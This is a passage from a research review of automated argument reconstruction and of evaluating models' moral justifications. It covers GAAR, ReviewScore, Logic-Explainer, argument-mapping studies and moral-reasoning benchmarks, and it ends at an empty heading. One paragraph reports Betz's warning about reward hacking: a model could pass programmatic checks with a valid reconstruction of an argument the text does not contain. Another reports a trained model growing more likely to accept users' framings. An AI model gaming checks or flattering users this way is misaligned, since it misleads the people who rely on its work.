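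GAAR clearly beats AAR on fidelity to the text, but not the best prompted models. The validity percentages all fit a sample of 120 arguments, and a split of 49 to 51 could easily be chance in a sample that small. GAAR's advantage over a strong model with a good prompt is therefore the validity of its reconstructions, not their fidelity.

AAR's 21.4% measures only how often it beat a stronger system on general arguments. That result is compatible with the 4.47 out of 5 from human annotators, who scored AAR's reconstructions of peer reviews, the kind of text it was made for.

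The fidelity results also depend heavily on one model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the GAAR reconstructions, judged them inside the loop and then judged the comparisons in the table. A human expert reviewed a sample of its comparisons and found 89.5% of its decisions correct, as well as 207 of 209 translations into logic. These figures are encouraging, but checking a decision is easier than making it independently, and an error rate of about one in ten matters when several of the results are close to even.

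Ryu and colleagues also removed parts of GAAR to see which ones mattered. Without any fidelity check, the system won 25.3% of comparisons with the full version. When a single general question about fidelity replaced the three criteria, it won 38.2%. Removing one criterion at a time had little effect, and the weakest of these versions, which lacked the accuracy criterion, still won 45.9%.

### The Arguinas dataset

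The 3,175 arguments and GAAR's reconstructions of them make up a dataset called Arguinas. About 41% of the premises are implicit overall, but according to Ryu and colleagues, models leave less unstated in their arguments than people do. The implicit share is 38% in ordinary arguments by GPT models, compared with 52% in a 2010 debating handbook and 42% in *New York Times* debate columns.

Length may explain much of the difference. The handbook entries average 84 words and the GPT arguments 333, and a short argument has less room to spell things out. The newspaper columns are longer than the GPT arguments, and their share of implicit premises is only about four points higher. Even if models state a larger share of their premises, these figures count every implicit premise equally, so they don't show whether models state their moral principles. In the cheating example, the model stated none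 of its bridging premises.

GAAR could have produced a better dataset than Arguinas. Of five leading models compared running the engine, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting gave the most faithful reconstructions. Its rating implies that it would win about 71% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it cost more than four times as much, so Ryu and colleagues used Claude to build the dataset.

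Arguinas is a dataset made to teach smaller models critical thinking. Two models were trained first on Arguinas, then on seven tasks such as judging argument quality and legal reasoning. On six of the seven tasks, both did better than with any alternative training data. The improvement over the best alternative was usually less than one percentage point, though it reached 3.4 points on one task. Lower-quality reconstructions helped less, which is modest evidence that the quality of a reconstruction matters for more than passing the solver's test.

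### Graphs without a validity test

Argument mining uses software to find claims in text and work out how they relate, usually producing a graph much like an argument map. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require arguments to be valid.

One system prompts a language model in stages. The model lists the claims in a passage, merges duplicates, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and picks the main conclusion. It then looks for claims that support or attack the conclusion, and repeats the search for each claim it finds. Later stages attach any leftover claims, distinguish linked premises from convergent ones and add implicit premises. The system doesn't let a claim support itself through a circle of other claims.

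It also distinguishes an attack on a claim from an undercut. If somebody argues that it rained because the lawn is wet, a critic could attack the premise by saying the lawn isn't wet, or undercut the argument by accepting that the lawn is wet but explaining that the sprinkler ran overnight.

In the cheating example, a graph like this can include the point about sparing the friend pain as an attack on the conclusion, without the weighing premise that a valid list needs. But a line marked "supports" doesn't show how strong the support is, and the system can't test whether the premises are sufficient, so a reviewer still has to judge every inference.

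Pirozelli and colleagues tested the system on 42 short textbook arguments, most a few sentences long. It found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time and the right links between claims 80.6% of the time, excluding arguments where it shared fewer than two claims with the textbook's diagram. It couldn't handle unstated conclusions, such as the one in Singer's argument about animal experiments. On average, two annotators rated the implicit premises 2.86 out of 3 and fidelity 2.92.

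Those ratings look generous given some of the published graphs. In one, about the cause of the universe, two of the implicit premises are the same sentence. In another, about thieves escaping past a guard, several added premises repeat in different words that a serious guard would have been awake. GAAR's solver wouldn't necessarily remove such repetitions, because it deletes only premises that no proof of the conclusion uses. That rule keeps a second convergent reason of the kind that AAR lost, but it can also keep duplicates, so GAAR has to rely on the parsimony check to catch them.

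The system did badly on two standard benchmarks, one of student essays and one of medical abstracts. On the essays, it scored 33.0 out of 100 for finding claims, compared with 85.2 for a system from 2022, and only 0.4 for linking them. The scores were low partly because a claim counted only if its boundaries matched the human annotation exactly. When Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct claims, the system scored 51.5 for links in the medical abstracts, 11.8 points more than the older system, but the comparison is unfair because the older system had to find the claims itself. On the longer essays, even with the correct claims supplied, the new system scored 22.9 for links, compared with 55.7 for the older one.

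Other recent systems use graphs or looser structures. *ARGUS* (Caputo, Greco and La Cava) combines a language model with a solver, but its solver works out which arguments in a network a person can accept together, based on which arguments attack each other. Suppose one argument is that the woman should help her sister because she promised. A second is that her son's broken arm excuses her, and a third is that the boy's father is already with him. The second attacks the first, but the third defeats the second, so a person can accept the first and third together. Because the solver considers only the attacks somebody has made, it also accepts a terrible argument that nobody has attacked.

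*GroundWork* (2026) uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to let people and language models work on the same structure while reasoning about a set of documents. Toulmin's model includes a warrant, the principle that connects the evidence to the claim, much as a bridging premise does.

### Training models to write Argdown

Gregor Betz, who wrote the guide to reconstruction with Brun, also worked on AAR and GAAR, so the similarities between these methods don't independently support any of them. He and Kyle Richardson had earlier developed DeepA2, which trained T5, a language model that predates ChatGPT, to carry out the steps of argument analysis. Its training arguments were synthetic or tidied up, as Ryu and colleagues point out, whereas AAR had to handle reviewers' unpolished prose.

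In *Argunauts* (2025), Betz announced a later project to train openly available models to reconstruct arguments in Argdown. Models' training data contains little Argdown, since a search of GitHub found only 266 files with Argdown examples, compared with 1.8 million for the common data format YAML. A harder problem, Betz argues, is that a reconstruction task has no single correct answer, because analysts can reasonably balance fidelity and plausibility differently.

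*Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes training that rewards models for passing checks a program can run. The Argdown must be written correctly, each formal inference must be valid, and every premise must be logically relevant. Some exercises ask for both a map and a logical reconstruction of the same passage, and the program checks that every box in the map matches something in the reconstruction.

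Betz acknowledges the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to pass the checks without doing the task well. The program can confirm that a premise refers to a marked passage in the text, but not that the two mean the same thing. A model could therefore earn the reward with a valid, well-organised reconstruction of an argument that the text does not contain.

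## Does laying out the premises make judgements of arguments more reliable?

Reconstructing an argument is worth a reviewer's effort only if he judges the argument better from a list of its premises than from the prose. Teachers have measured whether students reason better after a course in argument mapping. Ryu and colleagues, who built AAR, measured whether people and models agree more about an argument when they score its premises one at a time. The classroom studies used ordinary texts and Ryu and colleagues used peer reviews, so the results apply to models' moral justifications only by analogy.

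### Students who learn to map arguments

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, tested a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. In class, students mapped excerpts from philosophy papers in groups of two or three, while three instructors went round helping them. They also mapped new texts alone for about five and a half hours a week and revised their maps after individual feedback. The readings included well-known moral arguments, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion.

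Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar and 56 others formed a comparison group. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of a semester. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the comparison group by about 0.5. Measured against the typical spread of scores, that difference is an effect size of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

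The seminar students started with lower scores, 15.9 against 17.4, and people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next even without teaching. After Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the seminar's advantage shrank from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still a clear difference.

They also compared 15 essays from the seminar with 44 from a large introductory lecture course, all on the same readings and topics. The grader did not know who had written each essay. The seminar students presented the arguments more accurately (6.9 against 5.5) and understood them better (7.5 against 5.8). Accuracy matters most when reconstructing an argument, but 15 essays is a small sample.

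The students had applied for the seminar, so they may have been unusually keen. Cullen and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for comparison students who had wanted a place but not got one. But the comparison students had no training in argument analysis, practised far less and got no weekly feedback. The researchers were also teaching the method they were testing. As Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, the design can't separate the effect of the maps from that of an intensive course in analysing arguments. A seminar that spent the same hours writing numbered premises might have worked just as well.

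A closer comparison comes from Carnegie Mellon University's introductory philosophy course, where some instructors taught students to draw argument diagrams by hand over two semesters in 2004. The others taught argument analysis in the traditional way, mostly with paraphrases and lists of premises. At the start and end of each semester, the students, 269 in all, read short arguments, picked out the premises and conclusion, described how the premises fitted together, and said whether the argument was good and why. In both semesters, those who learned diagramming improved by 22 percentage points and the others by 18.

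The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for starting scores, but it was only four points. The other students were also learning to identify premises, so the result suggests that diagramming an argument adds a little to listing its premises. Even that is uncertain. Students chose their own classes, and the diagramming classes had weekly exercises on a common plan, while the others had no set curriculum for argument analysis. In the first semester, the diagramming class also took the second test as part of its final exam, when people try hard, while two of the three comparison classes took it on the last day of teaching.

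When students said whether an argument was good, markers gave credit for the right kind of reason, such as pointing out that a premise was false or did not support the conclusion, but did not check whether the verdict was right. So the diagramming students may have learned to explain their verdicts better without reaching the right verdict more often.

### Pooling the classroom studies

Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. The average gain, measured as an effect size, was about 0.7 overall and 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. By comparison, he cites gains of 0.11 for a semester at university alone and 0.34 for critical thinking courses in general.

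These comparisons are weaker than they look because each figure comes from different students and often a different test. Van Gelder, who developed Rationale, ran some of the studies himself, and many of the 26 were unpublished. He points out that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing a mapping course with a similar course without maps.

The choice of test may also have inflated the gains. According to Cullen and colleagues, most earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose two versions share some identical or barely altered questions. When students in more recent studies took both that test and LSAT questions, the effect on the LSAT questions was a third as large.

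The evidence has grown since then but is not much stronger. *Charting the field* (Chang, Lin and Hwang, 2025) reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, found through a search in February 2024. Thirty-four were quasi-experiments, which compare groups without randomly assigning students to them, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies also measured success in different ways, including standard tests, course grades, essays and the maps themselves, so their results are hard to combine.

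Chang and colleagues conclude that argument mapping is probably effective in limited, controlled settings, and they call for large randomised trials. They did not formally grade the quality of the studies, and their summaries need checking. For example, they give the size of one experiment as 190 students in one passage and 201 in another, and they list a paper subtitled "even pencil-and-paper argument mapping improves critical thinking skills" as a study of the Rationale software.

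They report that students who made either an argument map or a hierarchical outline remembered more of a text than students who only summarised it. If the same holds for judging arguments, the benefit comes from setting out the structure, and a numbered list may provide most of it without a map.

I find it plausible that months of practice at argument mapping improve people's reasoning. But the results of such a course can't show whether a reviewer would judge a model's answer better if someone laid out its premises, because students may apply the skill to ordinary prose without needing the premises listed.

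### Scoring peer reviews premise by premise

Ryu and colleagues came closer to answering this question in *ReviewScore*, their study of mistaken criticisms in peer reviews. They first asked annotators to score each criticism as a whole. The scores often diverged when a criticism mixed true and false premises or depended on an unstated false premise, because the annotators had to decide for themselves how much each premise mattered.

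Fifteen graduate students in AI annotated the main dataset in five groups of three. Each group annotated reviews of eight papers, for 40 papers in total, and the work took 244 hours. The reviews of these 40 papers contain 365 arguments and 1,521 premises. A pilot on five more papers brings the totals to 422 arguments and 1,748 premises, or about four premises per argument.

Annotators scored each argument as a whole from 1 to 5 for factual correctness. They then read AAR's reconstruction of it and scored every premise on the same scale. A score of 1 or 2 marked an argument or premise as faulty. Eight language models did the same two tasks, and Ryu and colleagues compared their scores with the annotators'.

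They combined the premise scores in two ways. Under the strict rule, one faulty premise makes the whole argument faulty, as in the definition of soundness. The other rule takes a weighted average, with each premise weighted from 0 to 2 according to how far it is from being trivially true.

The two rules can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a reviewer of the promise argument gives "You promised to help your sister" a score of 5 and a weight of 1. He gives "People ought to keep their promises" a score of only 2, because he thinks the principle has too many exceptions, and a weight of 2. The argument is faulty under the strict rule but passes under the weighted one, with an average of (5 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 3.

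For the strict rule, Ryu and colleagues measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model flags most of the arguments that people fault and few others. F1 more than doubled when the judges scored premises instead of whole arguments, rising from 0.157 to 0.462 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 0.218 to 0.481 for GPT-5. But even with the premises laid out, people had faulted only 36% of the arguments that Claude flagged and 42% of those that GPT-5 flagged.

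For scores on the five-point scale, they used a version of kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With premise scoring, kappa was 0.261 for Claude and 0.353 for GPT-5. An earlier version of the paper gives somewhat different figures, but it also shows how well people and models agreed on single premises before anyone combined the scores:

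| Model | F1: whole argument | F1: single premises | F1: premises combined | Kappa: whole argument | Kappa: single premises | Kappa: premises combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.185 | 0.262 | 0.458 | 0.153 | 0.280 | 0.380 |
| GPT-5 | 0.243 | 0.316 | 0.426 | 0.223 | 0.315 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.167 | 0.349 | 0.447 | 0.138 | 0.330 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.203 | 0.163 | 0.276 | 0.120 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

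For Claude and GPT-5, most of the rise in F1 came from combining the scores rather than from judging single premises. DeepSeek's F1 was lower on single premises than on whole arguments. The benefit of judging single premises is clearer in kappa, where all four models made at least half of their improvement before the scores were combined.

### Why agreement might rise without better judgement

F1 tends to rise when faulty items become more common, and the strict rule makes them more common. Suppose 5% of premises are faulty, each argument has four premises, and the faults are independent. About 19% of arguments would contain at least one faulty premise. A judge who flags 5% of premises at random would then get an F1 of about 0.05 on premises and 0.19 on arguments.

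That can't explain the whole result. In the earlier version of the paper, people faulted 17.7% of arguments and the models faulted 30.1% on average. Random flagging at those rates would give an F1 of about 0.22, roughly half what the better models achieved. But if people faulted fewer arguments when they scored them whole, some of the rise from 0.157 to 0.462 comes from the change in the rule.

Kappa corrects for chance, so it is less open to this objection, but averaging several scores can still raise it by cancelling out some of the random error in each. An exam with four questions is more reliable than an exam with one, even if the questions are no better. This is a real advantage of premise scoring, but reviewers might get some of it by scoring the whole argument four times.

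Higher agreement also doesn't show that premise scores were more accurate about the reviewed papers. Human scores were the study's only standard, and that standard differed between the two methods. Ryu and colleagues compared whole scores with human whole scores, and premise scores with human premise scores.

The annotators agreed moderately with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, had a median of 0.489 across the five groups for all kinds of review comment, and 0.457 for arguments. Those figures were calculated after disagreements were rechecked, so the annotators probably agreed less when they first scored independently. Alpha ranged from 0.254 to 0.663 across the groups, and most disagreements involved annotators who knew less about the papers' topics. Alpha wasn't reported separately for arguments scored whole, so these results can't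 show whether laying out the premises helped people agree.

Every judge also worked from the same reconstruction of each argument. In practice, two reviewers might start from different reconstructions and disagree about what the premises are before scoring them. A later section covers how often that happens. The annotators skipped premise scoring for reconstructions they rated below 4 out of 5 for textual fidelity, so the results exclude the arguments that AAR reconstructed least faithfully.

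Listing premises can also create new mistakes. One criticism included the premise that a method uses the prompt "let's do this step by step", when the actual prompt was "Let's think step by step". All three annotators gave this premise a 5 because the wording made no difference to the criticism, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave it a 2. Under the strict rule, that one pedantic score would mark the whole argument as faulty, whereas a judge reading the full criticism might never have noticed the wording.

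Letting Claude Sonnet 4 read the reply from the paper's authors also raised its F1 for arguments, from 0.329 to 0.447 with premise scoring and from 0.211 to 0.286 with whole scoring. A reviewer who has laid out a model's premises may therefore still benefit from the other side's response to them.

### Other recent tests

Two papers from 2026 report agreement for one of the two formats but don't compare the two. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators scored models' reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases step by step. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but kappa was only 0.14. The paper attributes the low kappa to nearly all the scores being alike, which makes high agreement likely by chance alone.

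*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two whole arguments was more persuasive. They agreed with one another 56% of the time, not much better than chance, and alpha was 0.118. A language model matched the majority choice 72% of the time. These results are not directly comparable with the legal ones, because people can disagree about what persuades them and still agree about which premises are true.

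### Claims that nobody has argued for

*ReviewScore* also covers claims, which are criticisms without a supporting reason. One reviewer wrote that a paper's findings were "somewhat trivial". The annotators scored this claim 3, 4 and 4, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored it 2 on the grounds that the findings were important.

Agreement was lowest on claims like this. Kappa between models and people ranged from 0.024 to 0.180, and the median alpha among annotators fell to 0.392. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0 to 0.240, but people had faulted only about five of the 92 claims, so a single case could change those scores considerably. When models and people disagreed about a claim, Ryu and colleagues traced the disagreement to value judgements or missing reasons in 36% of cases.

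When reviewers score the premises of a moral justification, they can check the factual ones, such as the premise that the woman promised to help her sister, much as the annotators checked statements about a paper. But the bridging premise is a value judgement, often one that the model has not argued for. Reviewers may therefore agree about most of the premises and still disagree about the principle that decides the verdict, although they could at least use the list to see where they disagree.

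## How do moral arguments fare in automated reconstruction?

A program that reconstructs a moral argument needs a source for the deciding principle. Few researchers have tested automated reconstruction on moral arguments, and they have handled the principle in different ways. One team gave a solver a list of moral rules and used the solver to check and repair a language model's explanations of why everyday acts are wrong. Another asked models to recover premises and conclusions from encyclopedia articles about moral philosophy.

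### Proving that it is wrong to crush a frog

The solver is part of Logic-Explainer, a system that Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) present in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*. The system starts from a one-sentence first-person account of an act, such as "I crushed the frog". The test sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral scenarios, and all of them describe unacceptable acts. The system therefore has to name the norm that the act violates (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty) and explain why, but it never has to decide whether the act is wrong.

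It works in six steps:

1. A parser labels who did the act ("I"), what the act was ("crushed") and who or what it affected ("the frog").
2. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, names a norm and writes an explanation. For the frog, the norm is care, and the explanation is that crushing is compression, compression is a pushing force, and frogs are animals.
3. The model translates the explanation into Prolog, a programming language of facts and if-then rules. "Frogs are animals" becomes `animal(X) :- frog(X)`, which reads "X is an animal if X is a frog".
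4. A solver called NLProlog works backwards from each possible violation, looking for facts that would prove it. The researchers supplied the moral rules, including the rule that physical harm to an animal violates care.
5. If the solver's best proof ends at the norm that the model named, the explanation counts as valid, and the system deletes any facts that the proof did not use.
6. If not, the system keeps only the facts that appeared in a proof. It asks the model for missing premises that would lead to the norm it named, then asks it to name the norm again. The new explanation goes back to step 3.

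The frog explanation never states that the act was physical harm. NLProlog fills this gap by measuring how similar words are in meaning. "Crush" scores 0.672 for similarity to "physical harm", "compression" 0.776 and "pushing force" 0.823. The solver takes the highest score and completes the proof by treating the pushing force as physical harm. That premise is false as a general claim, since people push children on swings without harming them, and "crush", the only one of the three terms that implies harm, scored lowest.

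Quan and colleagues used 166 easy and 145 hard statements to compare the system with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table shows how many explanations were valid and how well the model identified the norm that human annotators had chosen (F1 score out of 100).

| Method | Valid, easy | Valid, hard | Right norm, easy | Right norm, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
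| Chain of thought | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, no repair | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| After one repair cycle | 53.6% | 41.4% | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| After two | 62.0% | 51.7% | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| After three | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| People | n/a | n/a | 85.1 | 83.4 |

The improvement on the easy statements was from 22.9% to 65.1%, but about 17 of those 42 points came from the different prompt that Logic-Explainer uses before any repair, not from the solver.

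Repair also improved validity far more than accuracy. On the hard statements, three cycles raised the share of valid explanations, meaning those the solver could prove, by 23.5 points, but the score for identifying which norm the act violated rose by only 0.3.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. How Quan and colleagues counted validity is still worth examining, because anyone who checks a model's moral explanation with a solver has to make similar decisions.

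### What "valid" meant

Logic-Explainer's test was looser than the ordinary definition of validity, because it could accept similar words in place of a missing premise. In one case, a man offers to watch while his pregnant wife takes out the heavy trash. The system classed as valid an explanation of why he violated care, which said that lifting heavy objects may harm pregnant women, that heavy trash can injure anyone, and that caring for a pregnant spouse involves protecting her. But the supplied rules for care require actual harm, and all three premises could be true even if his wife was unhurt. A rule against letting people run needless risks would supply the missing premise, but the researchers' list didn't include one.

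Longer proofs can stray further from the original meaning. One published proof, about a speaker's parents' credit cards, goes from "their credit cards" to "lifting credit card without permission" because the two phrases have a similarity of 0.81. Imperfect matches lower a proof's overall score, but this proof still scored 0.296, above the system's acceptance threshold of 0.13.

The test was also stricter than ordinary validity in that an explanation failed if the solver found a higher-scoring proof of another norm, even when the model's own norm followed from the premises.

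The process never tested whether the moral rules were true, so the figures Quan and colleagues report measure something close to validity, not soundness. The solver treated the rules as certain, including the rule that disobeying a boss, judge, teacher or parent violates authority. An employee who refuses an order to falsify safety records breaks that rule, but most people would say she did the right thing. The rules provide no way to weigh competing reasons, so a proof can show at most that an act breaks a norm, not that it is wrong overall. Quan and colleagues accept that the system cannot reason precisely about complex dilemmas.

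### Incomplete explanations and their repair

Human evaluators sorted a sample of the invalid explanations into two groups. On average, 82.1% were missing a plausible premise, and adding it would make them valid without changing the argument. The rest had no discernible argument. In one of these, about a parent who lets his children have ice cream for every meal, the model listed the health risks of sugar at length and concluded that the parent had violated *liberty*.

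Other cases could have gone either way. One explanation said that drinking tequila in the teachers' lounge violates authority because the lounge is a workplace where alcohol is not appropriate. The evaluators found no discernible argument in it, though a reader could repair it by adding that drinking there disobeys the school. The evaluators accepted a similar repair for "I left from the prison without checking out", where the missing premise was that leaving is disobedient. The exact split therefore depends partly on how generous the evaluators were. Still, if most of the failures were incomplete arguments, a verdict of "invalid" often reflects how much the model left unstated, much as it would for the two-line promise argument.

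Repair creates a different problem for a reviewer because it can discard the model's original reasons, as it did in the prison case. The model first wrote that prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps everyone safe. After two repair cycles, its explanation was that leaving without permission breaches prison rules, disobeys the guards and challenges the legitimacy of the justice system. That version is valid, but it drops both original premises, including the one about safety, which was arguably the model's best reason.

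Unlike AAR, Logic-Explainer never compares the result with the original text. It was built to produce better explanations, so changes to the original text hardly matter for its purpose. But the result shows only that a different justification can be proved from the same rules, not whether the model's own justification was sound.

When Quan and colleagues used the system to build a public collection of explanations, they gave the model the correct norm at the start. The solver verified 247 of 311 explanations within four cycles, and the researchers completed the other 64 by hand. Finding a valid explanation is evidently not hard if one already knows the conclusion and can keep adding premises.

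### Translating moral language

The same team's next system replaced NLProlog with Isabelle, a proof assistant that requires exact logical steps. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) describes tests on everyday inferences and science questions, not moral cases. Few explanations were valid at first, often because syntax errors in the translation stopped the prover from working. On the hardest dataset, three of the models tested could repair only 3 to 5% of their explanations. A successor, described in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), repaired many more on that dataset and needed 31 to 59% fewer calls to a model, but it was not tested on moral cases either. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Sequent-Prover* that mistranslation remains a risk even for newer agents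 that write and correct their own solver programs with high accuracy.

Moral language may be especially hard to translate into logic. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, point out that a logical check needs premises and conclusions that translate unambiguously into formulas, and they doubt that moral reasoning often meets that condition. They divide moral reasoning into two steps. A model first works out what an abstract value requires in a particular situation, for example that loyalty requires the woman to keep her word to her sister. It then tests the consequences of each possible act against that requirement.

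The openly available models tested were weaker at the first part. This weakness is worrying because the precept serves as a bridging premise. Logic-Explainer could not have revealed this weakness fully, because the researchers had already written the general rules.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) made a more ambitious attempt in *Incoherent by Design?*. They used AI agents and human annotators to translate the moral answers of three small models into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible and obligatory. Each model answered three versions of a question about the same scenario, all framed in terms of the same ethical theory, and the researchers checked its answers for contradictions. The highest contradiction rate they report is 78%, or seven of nine pairs of answers, for one scenario under one theory. The next highest was 33%.

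The published examples suggest that the translation itself created some of the contradictions. In the scenario with the 78% rate, a woman tells her dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. The question in one version is whether lying is morally correct, and in another whether telling the truth is. The Llama model said in the first case that moral correctness depends on motivations and consequences, and in the second that it depends on weighing honesty against harm.

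The translators rendered "depends on" roughly as "if and only if" and used one symbol for the correctness of both acts. They then counted a conflict, because considering motives is not the same as having a duty to weigh harms. But the two formulas can be true together, so a solver would have found them consistent. The shared symbol also hides that the questions were about opposite acts, much as one letter hid the move from "is" to "ought" in GAAR's first draft of the abortion argument.

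In another example, the model called it "morally justifiable" to send library funds to small branches. The translators wrote this as an obligation, so the model's later remark that favouring busy branches might also be justifiable became a contradiction. If "justifiable" means only permissible, the two answers are compatible. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation can lose nuance when an answer is hedged or ambiguous. Models often hedge when they discuss morality, so I would not read the 78% as a measure of how often they contradict themselves.

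### Recovering philosophers' arguments

Kierans and colleagues compared models' reconstructions with reference arguments instead of using formal logic. They took three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and had the model Qwen3.7-Max write out each argument as premises and a conclusion. Human reviewers then removed about a third of the arguments, for instance because the paraphrase was unfaithful or the premises did not justify the conclusion.

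Each remaining argument could supply two kinds of question. A forward question asks a model for the conclusion given the premises, and a backward question asks for the premises given the conclusion. Both include the source passage. A judge model matches the answer against the reference, and the F1 score combines precision (the share of the answer's claims that match) with recall (the share of the reference claims that the answer includes).

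Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. All of them scored higher on backward questions, by about 0.08 on average. Giving them the whole article instead of the relevant paragraph barely helped.

Much of the shortfall in these scores came from the form of the answers. Models often listed several conclusions when the reference had one. A model that lists four, one of them right, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.4. Other answers lost marks by dividing a claim in two. One reference conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are both wrong even when they cause no pain. A model that listed deception and promise-breaking separately could score zero, because the judge looked for a single claim that matched the whole. Yet Davies and colleagues teach students to divide compound claims this way.

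In follow-up experiments with five newer models, telling the models how many premises to find had the largest effect. It raised four models' scores on backward questions from 0.46–0.52 to 0.60–0.68. Asking for exactly one conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.667 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200, because a single wrong guess scores nothing. A short preamble explaining what an argument is raised three models' scores by 0.07 to 0.11 on questions that named the theory.

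Each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with its best prompt. Kierans and colleagues picked those prompts after seeing the results, so they treat the range as an upper bound. In a fairer comparison, they gave every model the same instructions, including the number of premises on backward questions, and the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

Even that overstates how well the model would do in real reviewing, where the number of premises depends on the reconstructor, as in the cheating example, and nobody can tell the model how many to find.

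Removing the source passage from forward questions rarely lowered scores by much and often raised them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores rose by between 0.13 and 0.27, while the Claude models' scores hardly changed. Kierans and colleagues infer that models have already learned these famous arguments and that the passage's extra claims interfere. A simpler possibility is that the premises make the conclusion obvious. In a deontology example, one premise is that a right "strictly proscribes" using another person's body, labour or talents to benefit others, and the conclusion is that one must never use them merely as a means without consent. A model could infer that conclusion from the premise without the passage or prior knowledge of the argument. On either explanation, forward scores reveal little about how faithfully a model would reconstruct a justification it has never seen.

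The reference arguments are not always good ones either. The argument about deception has three premises:

1. False belief is intrinsically bad.
2. Deception and breaking promises cause false beliefs, or attempt to.
3. Acts that cause intrinsically bad states are wrong unless something overrides this.

The conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. But a lie that nobody believes causes no false belief, so the third premise does not cover it. The conclusion also omits the exception for overriding factors. The argument is therefore invalid as written, yet a model that reproduced it exactly would get full marks, while one that restored the exception might get fewer.

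Kierans and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and list further limits. One model wrote every reference argument, so the set may contain only the readings that model tends to find. A single annotator built the final set, and the judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (kappa = 0.52). Nobody has measured how well philosophers would do, so a score of 0.58 could mean that models reconstruct arguments badly, or that two competent readers often write the same argument differently.

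### Grading the steps

Other researchers examine a model's moral reasoning in more detail without reconstructing it as an argument. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a judge model checked whether reasoning traces met them. The "logical process" criteria concern how well a trace explains the way considerations bear on one another. Traces from 14 models met an average of 47.9% of these criteria according to the paper's results table, but 41.5% according to its text. They met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice.

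The criteria do not seem to favour particular verdicts. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same cases, the two sets scored almost the same. But a low score for logic doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning was illogical. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same family, possibly because they write out steps that larger models leave implicit. For models such as GPT-5, the traces were usually summaries, which may also omit steps. As with Logic-Explainer's invalid explanations, a grader can't easily distinguish a missing step from a bad one.

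A more direct approach is to ask the model for its reasoning steps. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to number them and explain why each is important. To check validity, a reviewer would instead need an explanation of how each step follows from the ones before it.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue better also judges better. They took dilemmas from classic novels and used the solver Z3 to check that each involved a real conflict, in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver checked only the dilemmas. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote competing arguments about them, judged which were better and learned from its own judgements.

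Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous moral questions, it changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases when the options appeared in the opposite order, down from 14.3%. But it also became more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test about the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

This shows how a justification can come to look stronger without better judgement behind it. The trained model used "must" and "should" much more often, and a reconstructor who took those words literally would write them into the premises and conclusion as duties. The result doesn't show that checking the logic of arguments is useless, because the reward came from the model's overall preference, which matched its ratings for rhetoric more closely than its ratings for logic.

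## How much do the reconstructor's choices change the verdict?

Models often leave their moral principles unstated, so the reconstructor has to supply them, and the reviewer judges a premise that the model never wrote. Several premises can fill the same gap, and some are more plausible than others. The theory of how to choose between them comes from philosophers who write about human arguments. We can infer from it that the choice can change the verdict on a model's answer, but not how often it does.

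### One answer, three verdicts

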